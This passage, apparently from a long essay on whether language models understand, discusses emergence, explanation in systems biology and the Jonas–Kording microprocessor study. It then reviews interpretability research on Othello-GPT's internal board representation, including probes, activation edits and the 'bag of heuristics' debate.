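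In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that such jumps may come from how researchers score answers. Suppose each answer has four digits, the model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. To get 1, 8 and 80 per cent of the answers right, the three models would need to get about 32, 53 and 95 per cent of the digits right. Accuracy per digit rises fairly steadily with size, while accuracy on whole answers seems to jump.

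This doesn't explain every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) describes a reply by Du and colleagues, who compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain threshold, and then they improved. This pattern appeared even on a continuous measure. In 2024, Lu and colleagues offered another explanation, attributing the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). According to Krakauer and colleagues, most of the about 100 papers covered in a 2025 survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci equate emergence with the sudden appearance of an ability.

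The dispute matters for forecasting what the next model will do, but it has little to do with weak emergence. Wei and colleagues compare different models, whereas Bedau compares the large-scale and small-scale facts about one system. An ability could be weakly emergent even if it improves smoothly with size, and one that appears suddenly might have a simple explanation. Krakauer and colleagues mention a program that doesn't work until somebody writes its last control loop. Its performance then jumps, but nobody would call that emergence.

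### Asking for a shorter description

Krakauer and colleagues want AI researchers to use "emergence" as physicists do, for cases where a system has a new and shorter description at a larger scale. A molecular description of a liquid requires the position and momentum of every molecule. Fluid dynamics uses a few bulk quantities, such as pressure, and still predicts how the liquid will flow. Once we know these quantities, the details of the molecules don't improve the prediction. To show that a language model has an emergent ability in this sense, researchers would have to find variables inside the network that let us predict its behavior without the details of its weights and activations.

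On this account, a failure to explain a network can't be evidence that its abilities are emergent. The account requires a short description of the whole, whereas Bedau's definition rules out any short derivation from the parts. A system could meet both requirements, but we can't show that a short description exists until we have found one, and by then we have explained part of the system.

Krakauer and colleagues also explain why good performance isn't enough. In what they call *knowledge-out* emergence, complex behaviour comes from many simple parts following simple rules. For example, quartz produces a voltage under pressure, although nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. In *knowledge-in* emergence, the system takes its complexity from a complex environment, as organisms, economies and language models do. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters individually to fit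 an enormous amount of human writing, so an impressive answer may reflect only how much writing the model was trained on. At the extreme, a model could match every detail of its data separately without a compact internal model, much as LOOK-UP, the program that stores past measurements, works without Newton's formula.

Krakauer and colleagues find some evidence of emergent capabilities, including a study in which a language model's error fell sharply as it acquired an internal structure for syntax, but they consider the evidence incomplete. They are more doubtful about emergent *intelligence*, which they define as using compact internal concepts to solve a broad range of problems with little effort. A physicist can take the inverse square law from gravity and apply it to electric charge, light or sound, whereas a calculator has many capabilities but can't adapt one of its procedures to a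 new purpose. They suspect that language models are more like vast collections of calculators, because training has rewarded capability and not efficiency. They quote researchers at Anthropic who found that a model's mechanisms were massively complex even in relatively simple contexts.

Models have become much more capable since that paper appeared in September 2025, but this doesn't refute it, because a system might solve hard problems by brute force. The paper's definition of intelligence is quite strict, though. Someone who needs ten pages for a proof that a better mathematician could write in one still understands the theorem. Our working definition of understanding doesn't require efficiency, so an inefficient network could meet it.

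The paper also argues that people, unlike monkeys, can reorganise their neural activity within minutes when somebody explains a task to them, and that nobody has shown this kind of emergence in a language model. The comparison is a little unclear, because instructions in a prompt do change a model's activations at once. Researchers could investigate whether the activations take on a comparable structure.

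Havlík takes a more generous view. He argues that networks are complex systems of the same general kind as those in physics and biology, and that their abilities are emergent because they belong to the whole network and nobody can deduce them from the behaviour of single neurons. He also applies Bedau's idea to training, hypothesising that the only way to find out what a network will learn may be to train it. As evidence of how sensitive training is, he cites a 2021 study by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing one initial weight by about one part in ten billion could have the same effect as choosing all the initial weights afresh.

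That is good evidence that nobody can predict the exact weights. It is weaker evidence about abilities, because two networks with very different weights may be able to do much the same things, just as different starting patterns in 2-2 Life all produce slime. Havlík describes "scaling laws", which predict a model's average error quite accurately from its size, its data and the computing power used in training. These laws are generalisations from experience, so they don't count as derivations in Bedau's sense, but they show that some large-scale facts about networks are predictable in practice. Havlík also suggests that nobody could deduce a network's abilities even in principle, but the difficulty of doing so today doesn't establish that.

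Havlík agrees with Krakauer and colleagues that we can't tell from a graph of test scores whether an ability is emergent, and have to consider what happens inside the network. They differ over what we should expect to find there. Havlík requires only that many simple parts interact to produce an ability that none of them has. The slime in 2-2 Life also arises from the interaction of simple parts, so we can't use this standard to tell which systems understand anything.

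Havlík comes closest to an argument for understanding when he discusses *grokking*. In some experiments, a network first memorised its training examples and did no better than chance on new ones. Then, long after it seemed to have stopped improving, it began to get the new ones right. Havlík treats this as a transition from memorising to understanding. It may be one, but the evidence for that is the network's success on new examples. If it had reached the same accuracy gradually, we would have just as much reason to think it had learned the general pattern.

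## Settling for the right amount of explanation

Biologists know a great deal about cells, though they have not fully explained any of them. Like language models, cells have huge numbers of simple parts, and it is hard to predict from the parts what the whole will do. Biologists and philosophers of biology have therefore had to ask what sort of explanation a given question needs. People who call a language model unexplained seldom ask this, so it is often unclear what they think is missing.

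### Parts, activities and organisation

Many philosophers of biology hold that we explain something by describing the mechanism responsible for it. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what each part does, and how the parts are organised. To explain how the heart pumps blood, we describe its chambers and valves, the contractions of its muscle, and the order in which these parts act. We don't have to describe every cell, and Matthiessen points out in *Mechanistic Explanation in Systems Biology* that doing so would only hide the pattern we wanted to understand.

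For some systems, though, a list of parts and activities isn't enough. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen therefore proposed adding mathematics that describes how the parts change over time, and call the result a dynamic mechanistic explanation. In *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation*, Brigandt, Green and O'Malley illustrate it with circadian rhythms, the cycles of about 24 hours found in most organisms. In a much simplified version, a gene produces a protein that builds up until it shuts the gene off. The protein then breaks down, and the gene starts again.

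One can follow this loop on a diagram but can't tell from it whether the rhythm will last. Suppose that whenever the protein is some amount above or below its average level, twelve hours later it is *k* times that amount on the other side of the average. If *k* is 0.5 and the protein starts 100 units above average, it will be only about 6 units above average two days later, and the rhythm will soon be gone. If *k* is 1, the swings stay the same size. For the rhythm to recover from disturbances, *k* has to be more than 1 for small swings and less than 1 for large ones. The diagram is the same in all these cases, so a biologist who has only the diagram can explain why the level rises and falls, but not why it is still doing so a week later.

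### A switch that stays on

Both kinds of explanation follow a mechanism from one moment to the next, either mentally or on a computer. Brigandt, in *Explanation of Molecular Processes without Tracking Mechanism Operation*, argues that some good explanations don't do this. His example is bifurcation analysis, which identifies a system's steady states and how they appear or vanish as conditions change.

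A simple switch shows the idea. Suppose that a protein stimulates its own production, and that an outside signal also stimulates it. If *x* is the amount of protein, *s* the strength of the signal, and *r* the rate at which the cell removes the protein, the amount might change at the rate

dx/dt = s + x²/(1 + x²) − rx

The middle term is the production that the protein itself stimulates, which levels off when there is a lot of the protein. With *r* at 0.4 and no signal, production and removal balance when *x* is 0, 0.5 or 2. The balance at 0.5 is unstable, because with slightly less protein the amount falls to 0, and with slightly more it climbs to 2. So the switch has an "off" state at 0 and an "on" state at 2.

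Suppose the switch is off and the signal gets stronger. The off state moves up and the unstable state moves down, until they meet at a signal of about 0.042 and both disappear. This is called a saddle-node bifurcation. Above that signal, only the on state remains, so the protein level rises to a little over 2. When the signal stops, the off state exists again, but the protein level is far above it and settles back to 2. Turning the switch off would take a signal below about −0.11, which is impossible because the amount of signal can't be negative.

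We can also calculate when a switch of this kind will reverse. With no signal, any steady state other than 0 must satisfy rx² − x + r = 0, which has two solutions only if *r* is less than 0.5. If the cell removes the protein faster than that, the switch can't stay on without a signal. With *r* at 0.55, for example, it turns on when the signal rises above about 0.083 and off again when the signal falls below about 0.047.

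Brigandt describes real systems of both types. In budding yeast, a rise in one protein pushes the cell into the phase in which it copies its DNA. The cell stays in that phase even after the protein disappears, so it doesn't flip back and forth. A different protein later returns it to the start of the cycle. Programmed cell death has to be permanent, and in a model of it the process would reverse only at a negative concentration, which is impossible. When the modellers removed one feedback loop, the process became reversible.

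Another group had simulated programmed cell death many times with different starting amounts of a trigger, and the results suggest that the response stays high once the trigger passes some threshold. Brigandt argues that no number of such runs explains why it stays high, or why removing the trigger wouldn't bring it down. That seems right, since each run shows only one case, and we want to know why the response can't fall in any of them. Someone with the equation for our switch can answer that without knowing which molecules are involved, so whether the switch is "explained" depends on what we wanted to know about it.

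### Control without a full mechanism

Miles MacLeod and Nancy Nersessian spent five years studying how people in two systems biology laboratories build models. *Modeling complexity* (2018) describes how far this work is from the ideal, in which a modeller starts with a complete diagram of the reactions and enough data to calculate how strong each one is. The diagrams had gaps, the data came from experiments done under different conditions, and collaborators could rarely run a missing experiment when a modeller needed it. One modeller had to improve a model of how a bacterium breaks down sugar. The existing version reproduced a known peak in one substance at the initial glucose level but not at higher levels, and she had measurements for only some of the quantities in the model. She had to guess where the error was by changing values and watching what the model did.

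MacLeod and Nersessian note that the networks people model this way seem too small for the field's main goals, especially prediction. They suggest this is partly because a person can think through only so much, even with a computer's help.

MacLeod and Nersessian's 2015 paper *Modeling Systems-Level Dynamics* (summarised by Brigandt and colleagues) discusses a model of how plants make lignin, a substance that hardens cell walls. Biofuel producers want plants with less of it. Because the model relied on estimated values, it may not have explained the whole system's behaviour in terms of its parts. But the researchers used it to find a robust relation between certain components and the amount of lignin, which showed them where to intervene and gave them some insight into how the system works.

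Matthiessen is more optimistic about mechanisms, and defends them against philosophers such as Pierre-Alain Braillard, who think that systems biology also offers explanations of a different kind. Their main example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in straight runs and occasionally tumbles to change direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical around it is rising. But in a uniform concentration, however high, its tumbling returns almost exactly to the usual rate.

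Engineers know a design that does this, called integral feedback. Let *y* be the rate of tumbling, y₀ the usual rate, and *z* an internal quantity that reduces tumbling. If *z* changes at the rate

dz/dt = k(y − y₀)

then *z* can stop changing only when *y* equals y₀. So if the system settles down at all, it settles at the usual rate. In 2000, Yi and colleagues showed that a successful model of *E. coli* contains integral feedback, and argued that any system that adapts this well must contain it. Braillard takes this to explain why the bacterium has the structure it has, whatever molecules it is made of.

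Matthiessen objects that a thermostat can use integral feedback too, and that we surely want a science that distinguishes a bacterium from a thermostat. Integral feedback also doesn't explain why another bacterium, *B. subtilis*, has three adaptation systems where *E. coli* has one. Matthiessen thinks Yi and colleagues narrowed down the mechanisms worth considering, which is one step towards a mechanistic explanation.

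This is a good objection if we are asking how *E. coli* controls its tumbling, because the answer has to mention the proteins. It is less convincing if we are asking why the tumbling returns to the same rate at every concentration. The equation explains that, and I don't see why the explanation is worse for also applying to thermostats. Matthiessen could reasonably call the lignin model an unfinished description of a mechanism, but the researchers would still know where to intervene.

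### The radio and the microprocessor

Settling for a partial explanation is risky if we misjudge which part we have. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagines his fellow biologists trying to repair his wife's old transistor radio, which has about a hundred components. They buy many identical working radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and see which ones stop playing. Somebody discovers that a long metal object is essential and names it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds that some radios don't need it but do need a graphite object, the Really Important Component, and a long controversy follows. (A reader who knows radios will recognise two aerials.)

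These methods would find a burnt-out part. They would probably fail if the radio had gone out of tune, because nobody can see that from how the parts look or connect. Lazebnik thinks a repairman would succeed because engineers have a standard, quantitative language for circuits. He also doubts that the complexity of cells is a good excuse, since even his radio would overwhelm an average biologist, and a method that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one.

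Fifteen years after his thought experiment about a radio, Jonas and Kording did something similar with a computer chip. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they used standard methods from neuroscience to analyse a complete simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The chip has 3,510 transistors of the type they studied, and engineers understand it at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two numbers, for instance) and stores the result.

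The chip's "behaviours" were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the researchers only started them up. They disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (These figures add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.) Each of the 186 belongs to some simple circuit, such as one that adds, which the affected game happened to use when it started, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a Donkey Kong transistor.

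The other methods found real structure but mostly failed to show what it was for:

- The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. None of the five that the researchers display has anything directly to do with brightness.
- A statistical test of which regions influence which correctly found that the chip's registers, which store numbers, affect its accumulator, which collects results. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
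- When the researchers condensed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, two closely followed the chip's clock and one followed its switching between reading and writing memory. They could recognise these because they already had a list of 25 signals whose purposes they knew.

Jonas and Kording had perfect data on the chip and could alter anything in it, but none of their analyses led them to its cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions. A researcher who concluded from this that the chip doesn't follow instructions would be wrong. We can tell that the analyses had little power to detect the cycle only because we already know how the chip works.

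The researchers tried a particular set of methods on three rather similar tasks, and they warn against generalising too readily from chips to brains. Still, the experiment shows how little we learn from damage alone. If a language model can no longer name capitals after someone removes a neuron, that neuron may not have stored capitals, just as the transistor did not store Donkey Kong. Researchers have much better evidence if they predict a particular change and get it, as in the swap of Texas for California.

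### Knowing about the board without knowing the algorithm

Suppose researchers train a network to continue lists of moves in a board game, and want to know whether it represents the board. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt tests by Jacqueline Harding that turn the usual conditions for representation into experiments. A probe should be able to tell from the network's activations whether a square is empty, and the network's moves should get worse if researchers erase that information. If they copy in the activations that normally go with an occupied square, the network should treat an empty square as occupied.

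A network could pass all these tests without anyone knowing how it works out the board. It might update the whole board after each move, or it might take each square separately and look back for the last move that affected it. The tests don't show which algorithm it uses, but we don't need to know that to conclude that it has an internal board that guides its play. Similarly, if someone playing blindfold chess can tell you what is on every square and plays sensibly, you can be confident that she knows the position even if you don't know how she keeps track of it.

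We have good reason to distrust a single result from copying in activations. The copying may put the network in a state it would never reach by itself, and then we could learn little from its response about how it normally works. This explanation becomes less plausible if the researchers change many different squares in many different games and correctly predict the effect each time.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. The claim about the board requires more than behavioural faithfulness, since a program that used no board could give the same outputs, but much less than a step-by-step match with the whole network.

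Other claims need more support. Whether the network will keep track of the board in games far longer than any it was trained on depends on its algorithm, because some algorithms might break down in longer games. To claim that the network understands the game, in our working sense, researchers have to show that the internal board supports reliable prediction in new games. That requires a wider range of tests, but perhaps no more knowledge of the algorithm.

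### Whether people can understand what networks do

Looking for a board is fairly easy because people already have the concept of one, but a network might also use concepts that nobody has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if it matters to the network's computation but humans can't understand it, even with help. In the strong version of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of the relevant kind, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In the weak version, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture, without arguments, but they think interpretability can't explain networks unless the weak version is true.

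Whether we can explain a network depends on what counts as success. If people could understand only a fifth of what matters in a game-playing network, they would never explain all of it, but they might still explain how it represents the board.

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether the principle is true. Researchers usually look for things they can name, so we would expect them to find features that people understand. Their failures aren't strong evidence of alien concepts either. People designed every part of the MOS 6502 microprocessor, so it contains nothing alien, and the methods of neuroscience still failed to reveal how it works.

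Even if the principle is false, networks might still have understanding. A network might predict the weather very well with an internal model built from quantities that no meteorologist could grasp. It would meet our working definition, although that would be harder to show.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions a different assumption, that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biological mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in a larger process, or explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of channels in the neuron's membrane. Neither level is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing a network by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and change what the network does.

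This seems to conflict with Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who argue that each network has a unique "ur-explanation", given by its own internal computations, which researchers should try to match. But they also accept that the best explanation for a particular person depends on what they already know, what they want to do and how much precision they need. And Williams and colleagues don't deny that networks have mechanisms people could understand. Both groups could agree that a network represents a board and that it multiplies matrices. Someone who objects that a model can't be representing anything because it is "only" multiplying matrices is assuming that just one of these descriptions can be right.

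### Where the comparison with biology fails

Biologists often settle for less than a full mechanism because they can't measure what they need. The lignin modellers, for example, had to estimate values that nobody had measured. Researchers who study a neural network can read every weight and activation exactly, change any of them, and repeat an experiment as often as they like with the same result. They can't blame missing data, so we may reasonably expect a fuller explanation from them.

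Researchers have the same kind of access to a neural network that Jonas and Kording had to their chip, so in this respect a network is more like the chip than like a cell. But that access didn't get Jonas and Kording very far, so it is hard to say how much more it will let researchers explain. An engineer would at least know to look for adders in the chip, because its designers put them there deliberately, but nobody can give interpretability researchers a list of the parts in a language model.

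Researchers who study language models have some advantages that Jonas and Kording lacked. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more if they could have controlled exactly what code the chip was running, for instance by making it repeat the same sum. This kind of control is easy with a language model, because researchers can write whatever prompts they like, including pairs that differ by a single word. They can also train a small network on a task they understand completely, so they know in advance what a correct internal model would have to contain.

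## Testing for a world model where the right answer is known

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Black and White each start with two discs in the centre and take turns adding one. A new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc never leaves the board, but it may change colour many times.

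The list of moves so far in a board game is enough to work out the position of every piece, and therefore which moves are legal, but the list doesn't look like a board. Researchers can train a network on such lists, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board, and then look for a representation of the board inside it. They know what they should find because a short program can work out the true position after any list of moves.

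### Legal moves from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Each playable square had its own symbol, and the network started with no information about which squares were neighbours. One copy learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. The copy trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship copy and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

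To check whether the network had memorised whole games, the researchers picked one of Black's four possible first moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained another copy on 20 million of the remaining games. This copy still chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time when tested on games it could not have seen.

That rules out memorised games, but not what the researchers call "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between moves that doesn't represent the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the alternative with an animal that reliably calls out legal moves in your game. If you found two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matched your board, you would conclude that the animal was keeping track of the board and basing its calls on it. The seeds alone don't quite show that the calls depend on them,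 because the animal might lay them out and never look at them. You could test this by swapping one seed and listening for a different call.

### Reading the board off the activations

If the network represents the board, that representation would have to be somewhere in its activations. Othello-GPT computes 512 of these numbers at each layer for each move. Researchers run many games through the trained network, record the activations, and train a probe for each square to tell whether it is empty, black or white. The simplest kind is a linear probe. For each of the three possible states, it multiplies the 512 activations by 512 weights and adds up the results. It then picks the state with the highest total. The researchers test the probes on games that they didn't use for training.

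Li and colleagues' linear probes did badly, getting 20.4 per cent of the squares wrong even at the best layer. The same kind of probe got 26.7 per cent wrong in an untrained network, which preserves some information about the moves because they are its input. Training therefore seemed to have added little. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board at all, it didn't do so in a simple linear form.

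They then tried a nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network. Its error fell to 1.7 per cent on the trained network but stayed at 25.4 per cent or more on the untrained one.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. A powerful enough probe could learn how discs change colour and apply this to whatever record of the moves it finds in the activations. The same probe failed on an untrained network given the same moves, which is some evidence against this. The evidence isn't conclusive, because random weights may scramble the moves too badly for any probe of this size to use, while a trained network might keep them in a more usable form without representing the board.

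### Black and white, or mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of this worry by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. They tested these and the older probes on the same network.

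| Labels | Type of probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

Always guessing the likeliest state for each square at that point in the game gives 61.8 per cent.

The new labels make sense in hindsight, because a move is legal if it traps the *opponent's* discs, whatever their colour. A network that uses "mine" and "yours" can therefore use the same rules for both players.

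A little algebra shows why the first linear probes had to fail. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = 1. Suppose the network stores *m* and *t* perfectly, each in its own direction. A linear probe can only compute a sum such as *am* + *bt* + *c* and check whether it is positive. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal, so *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c* must both be positive. Adding them gives 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. The disc is white when *m* and *t* differ, so *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c* must both be negative, which by the same addition makes *c* negative. No choice of weights can therefore classify all four cases correctly. A nonlinear probe can multiply *m* by *t*, which is probably much of what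 Li and colleagues' probe was doing. That probe did supply some of the structure, but only a small conversion and not the rules by which discs change colour.

We can also ask how well a probe could do with no network at all. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a program on simple facts about each square, such as whether anyone had played there, which player had, and how long ago. The program never worked out which discs had changed colour. It still got 80 per cent of the squares right with black and white labels and 81 per cent with mine and yours. Garg calls this score the floor, and measures how far a probe gets from the floor towards a perfect score:

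share recovered = (probe's accuracy − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

The linear probe with mine and yours closed (0.986 − 0.81) ÷ 0.19, or about 92 per cent, of the gap between the 81 per cent floor and perfect accuracy. The linear probe with black and white scored 74 per cent, which is better than the 62 per cent from guessing but worse than the floor, which one could reach by remembering who had placed each disc.

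Garg's nonlinear black and white probe got 89 per cent of the squares right, so it recovered only 45 per cent of the gap. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than Li and colleagues did, which makes this result weaker evidence against the original study. Li and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 98 per cent, which would recover roughly 90 per cent of the gap.

### Changing one square

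The next step is to change the internal board and see whether the predicted moves change with it. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, give the simplest version of the method:

h′ = h + α × w ÷ ‖w‖

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the probe's list of weights for the state we want a square to have, ‖w‖ is the length of *w*, and α sets the strength of the change.

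Suppose *h* has only two activations, (2, −1), and a square's probe has the weights (3, 4) for "mine" and (3, −2) for "yours". The totals are 3×2 + 4×(−1) = 2 for "mine" and 3×2 + (−2)×(−1) = 8 for "yours", so the probe classifies the square as "yours". The length of (3, 4) is 5, so with α at 2.5 we add (2.5/5) × (3, 4) = (1.5, 2) to the activations and get (3.5, 1). The totals are now 14.5 for "mine" and 8.5 for "yours", so the probe classifies the square as "mine".

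Suppose Black has just opened a game at F4. Black now has discs on D4, E4, F4 and E5, White has one on D5, and White can legally play D3, F3 or F5. We then change E4 in the network's internal board from "yours" to "mine", which puts a white disc there. F3 is no longer legal, because there is no black disc to trap between F3 and D5. Three new moves become legal, because White could now trap D4 from C4, E5 from E6, or F4 from G4. A network that used its internal board would predict C4, D3, E6, F5 and G4. If the change had no effect on a network's predictions, the network would still predict D3, F3 and F5, and we would count four errors, one for including F3 and three for leaving out C4, E6 and G4.

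No legal game could produce this altered board. It has five discs, so only one move can have been played, and every opening move turns a white disc black. The network therefore could not have learned which moves follow from such a position from examples in its training data.

Li and colleagues did this with a more complicated edit, which repeatedly adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new state. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 positions that legal play could reach, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 positions that it could not. They had to edit several layers in turn. In one example, after they changed a disc's colour at one layer, the next layer restored the true colour, presumably because it still had access to the original moves.

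Nanda and colleagues got similar results by addition, as in the formula. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once and still got almost no errors. However, they tried ten strengths for each change in each test case, so a fixed strength would probably do somewhat worse.

These results are hard to explain unless the network represents the board and uses that representation. The researchers chose each edit for its effect on the probe, and the probe contains no information about which moves are legal. The network must therefore already have been computing legal moves from the activations that the probe reads.

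The method can also give a negative result. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained several smaller networks, including some with a single layer. Even the smallest made legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from its single layer with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. But changing the network's internal representation of the board changed the predicted moves as expected only in the four-layer network, not in the one-layer network. The probe result alone would have wrongly suggested that the one-layer network uses a world model.

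### Seven other networks, and other rules

Othello-GPT is one small network, so its internal board representation might be peculiar to its design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. With the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 3 and 6 per cent. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models worse at Othello.

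Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, partly because a probe can pick up accidental correlations. They instead looked for a mapping from one model's activations to another's, and measured how similar the two sets were after mapping, with 100 per cent being a perfect match. The scores ranged from about 69 to 97 per cent, which they consider much stronger evidence of a world model than the earlier studies provided.

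Similar activations seem to me weaker evidence of a world model, because two networks could have them just by keeping a similar record of the moves. The models in this comparison had also learned from only 20,000 games. Those trained on random games still chose illegal moves between 24 and 38 per cent of the time, so they did not share an accurate grasp of the rules. The study also didn't test the effect of changing the activations. Its first result is more useful, because it shows that many different designs can learn to play legally.

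In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) intervened on networks that had each learned two games at once. One game was always a version of Othello with altered rules or altered names for the squares. In one variant, only the outermost two trapped discs change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. The researchers trained separate probes for each game. When they used the probe from ordinary Othello to change a network's internal board during a variant game, it worked nearly as well as the variant's own probe. So the network used much the same internal board for both games and applied different rules to it.

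The variant with scrambled names has the same rules as Othello, but each square goes by the name of another. The probe directions for the two games had a similarity of 0.03, on a scale where 1 is identical, and a single rotation raised it to 0.98. Random directions rotated to match as well as possible reached 0.68, which is a reason to be careful with scores like Yuan and Søgaard's, although they measured a different kind of match. The researchers then rotated the network's activations partway through an ordinary game, and the network went on to predict the right moves for the scrambled game almost perfectly. A network that had only learned correlations between particular names would not be able to do this.

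Many openings are legal in both games but lead to different boards, and the network has to predict moves for both. Chawla and colleagues traced how it does this for the variant in which only the outermost trapped discs change. A small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers responds to squares that would differ between the two games. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game, 48 per cent normally went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. Pushing the circuit one way raised this share to 68 per cent, and pushing it the other way cut it to 1 per cent. These results come from small networks, each trained on an equal mixture of two games, and a model that has to keep thousands of subjects apart may do it differently.

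### One board or many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which Jennifer Lin and three colleagues posted in 2024, argued that Othello-GPT seems to work out the board using many separate rules, each about a small part of it, rather than a single compact method. One neuron, for instance, roughly follows this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is often right, but A4 may have been legal because of another line of discs, and other rules then have to correct the mistake.

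Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for such rules by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the state of the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth of the network's eight layers, the tree accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activity. Many of these neurons respond when a particular square becomes a legal move along a particular line.

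To test whether the network uses these neurons, the researchers switched off those that should mark a square as legal along one line. They compared positions where the square was legal along that line with positions where it was legal along another. For the 48 squares outside the central block, the move's probability fell to under 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the first group and 0.76 per cent of the second. This tenfold difference shows that the descriptions of the neurons are at least partly right. But even in the first group, the probability stayed above that threshold more than nine times out of ten. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms they have not found.

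The network has a board as well as rules. The neuron for A4 helps to update the board, and the neurons that Singh and colleagues switched off use the board to find legal moves, so both sets of rules depend on it. The heuristics do count against the idea that the network has discovered one general rule for trapping discs and applies it everywhere, as a human programmer would. In this respect the network looks like a case of the fractured understanding that Freeborn expects.

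One reader of Lin's post replied that many local rules may be close to the best that a network of this design can do, and there is good reason to think so. A programmer would start with the opening position and update it after every move, up to 60 times. As Nanda and colleagues point out, Othello-GPT can't do that, because it would need about one layer per move and has only eight. It must work out the effects of many moves at once. Another suggestion was to look for grokking, in case longer training would replace the rules with something simpler.

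The pieces may also be more connected than the word "bag" suggests. Linear probes for the board use 192 directions, one for each of three possible states on each of 64 squares, and these directions could all be unrelated. Lee and colleagues fitted a probe that describes each direction as a combination of a square and a state, with the same three states for every square. It had slightly more than half as many weights as the ordinary linear probes and was about 99 per cent accurate. The network's representations of "mine" on different squares are therefore related, even if the rules that produce them are local.

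The network also seems to take shortcuts. If it always used the board to find legal moves, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found that the moves were complete first. Late in the game most empty squares are legal, so a network can often get the moves right without a full board. But the board still mattered, since errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11 when they changed the network's board in the second half of the game.

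### Where the board gives out

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts an earlier finding that the network trained on championship games doesn't treat the same board as the same state. It can predict a next move after one list of moves but not after another that leads to the same position. When researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have this problem.

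There were already signs of this in the probe results. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was wrong about 9.4 per cent of the squares in the network trained on championship games, compared with 1.7 per cent in the one trained on random games. Good players avoid most legal moves, so a network trained only on their games can predict moves fairly well from patterns that don't hold in unusual positions. Such patterns would help much less with random games.

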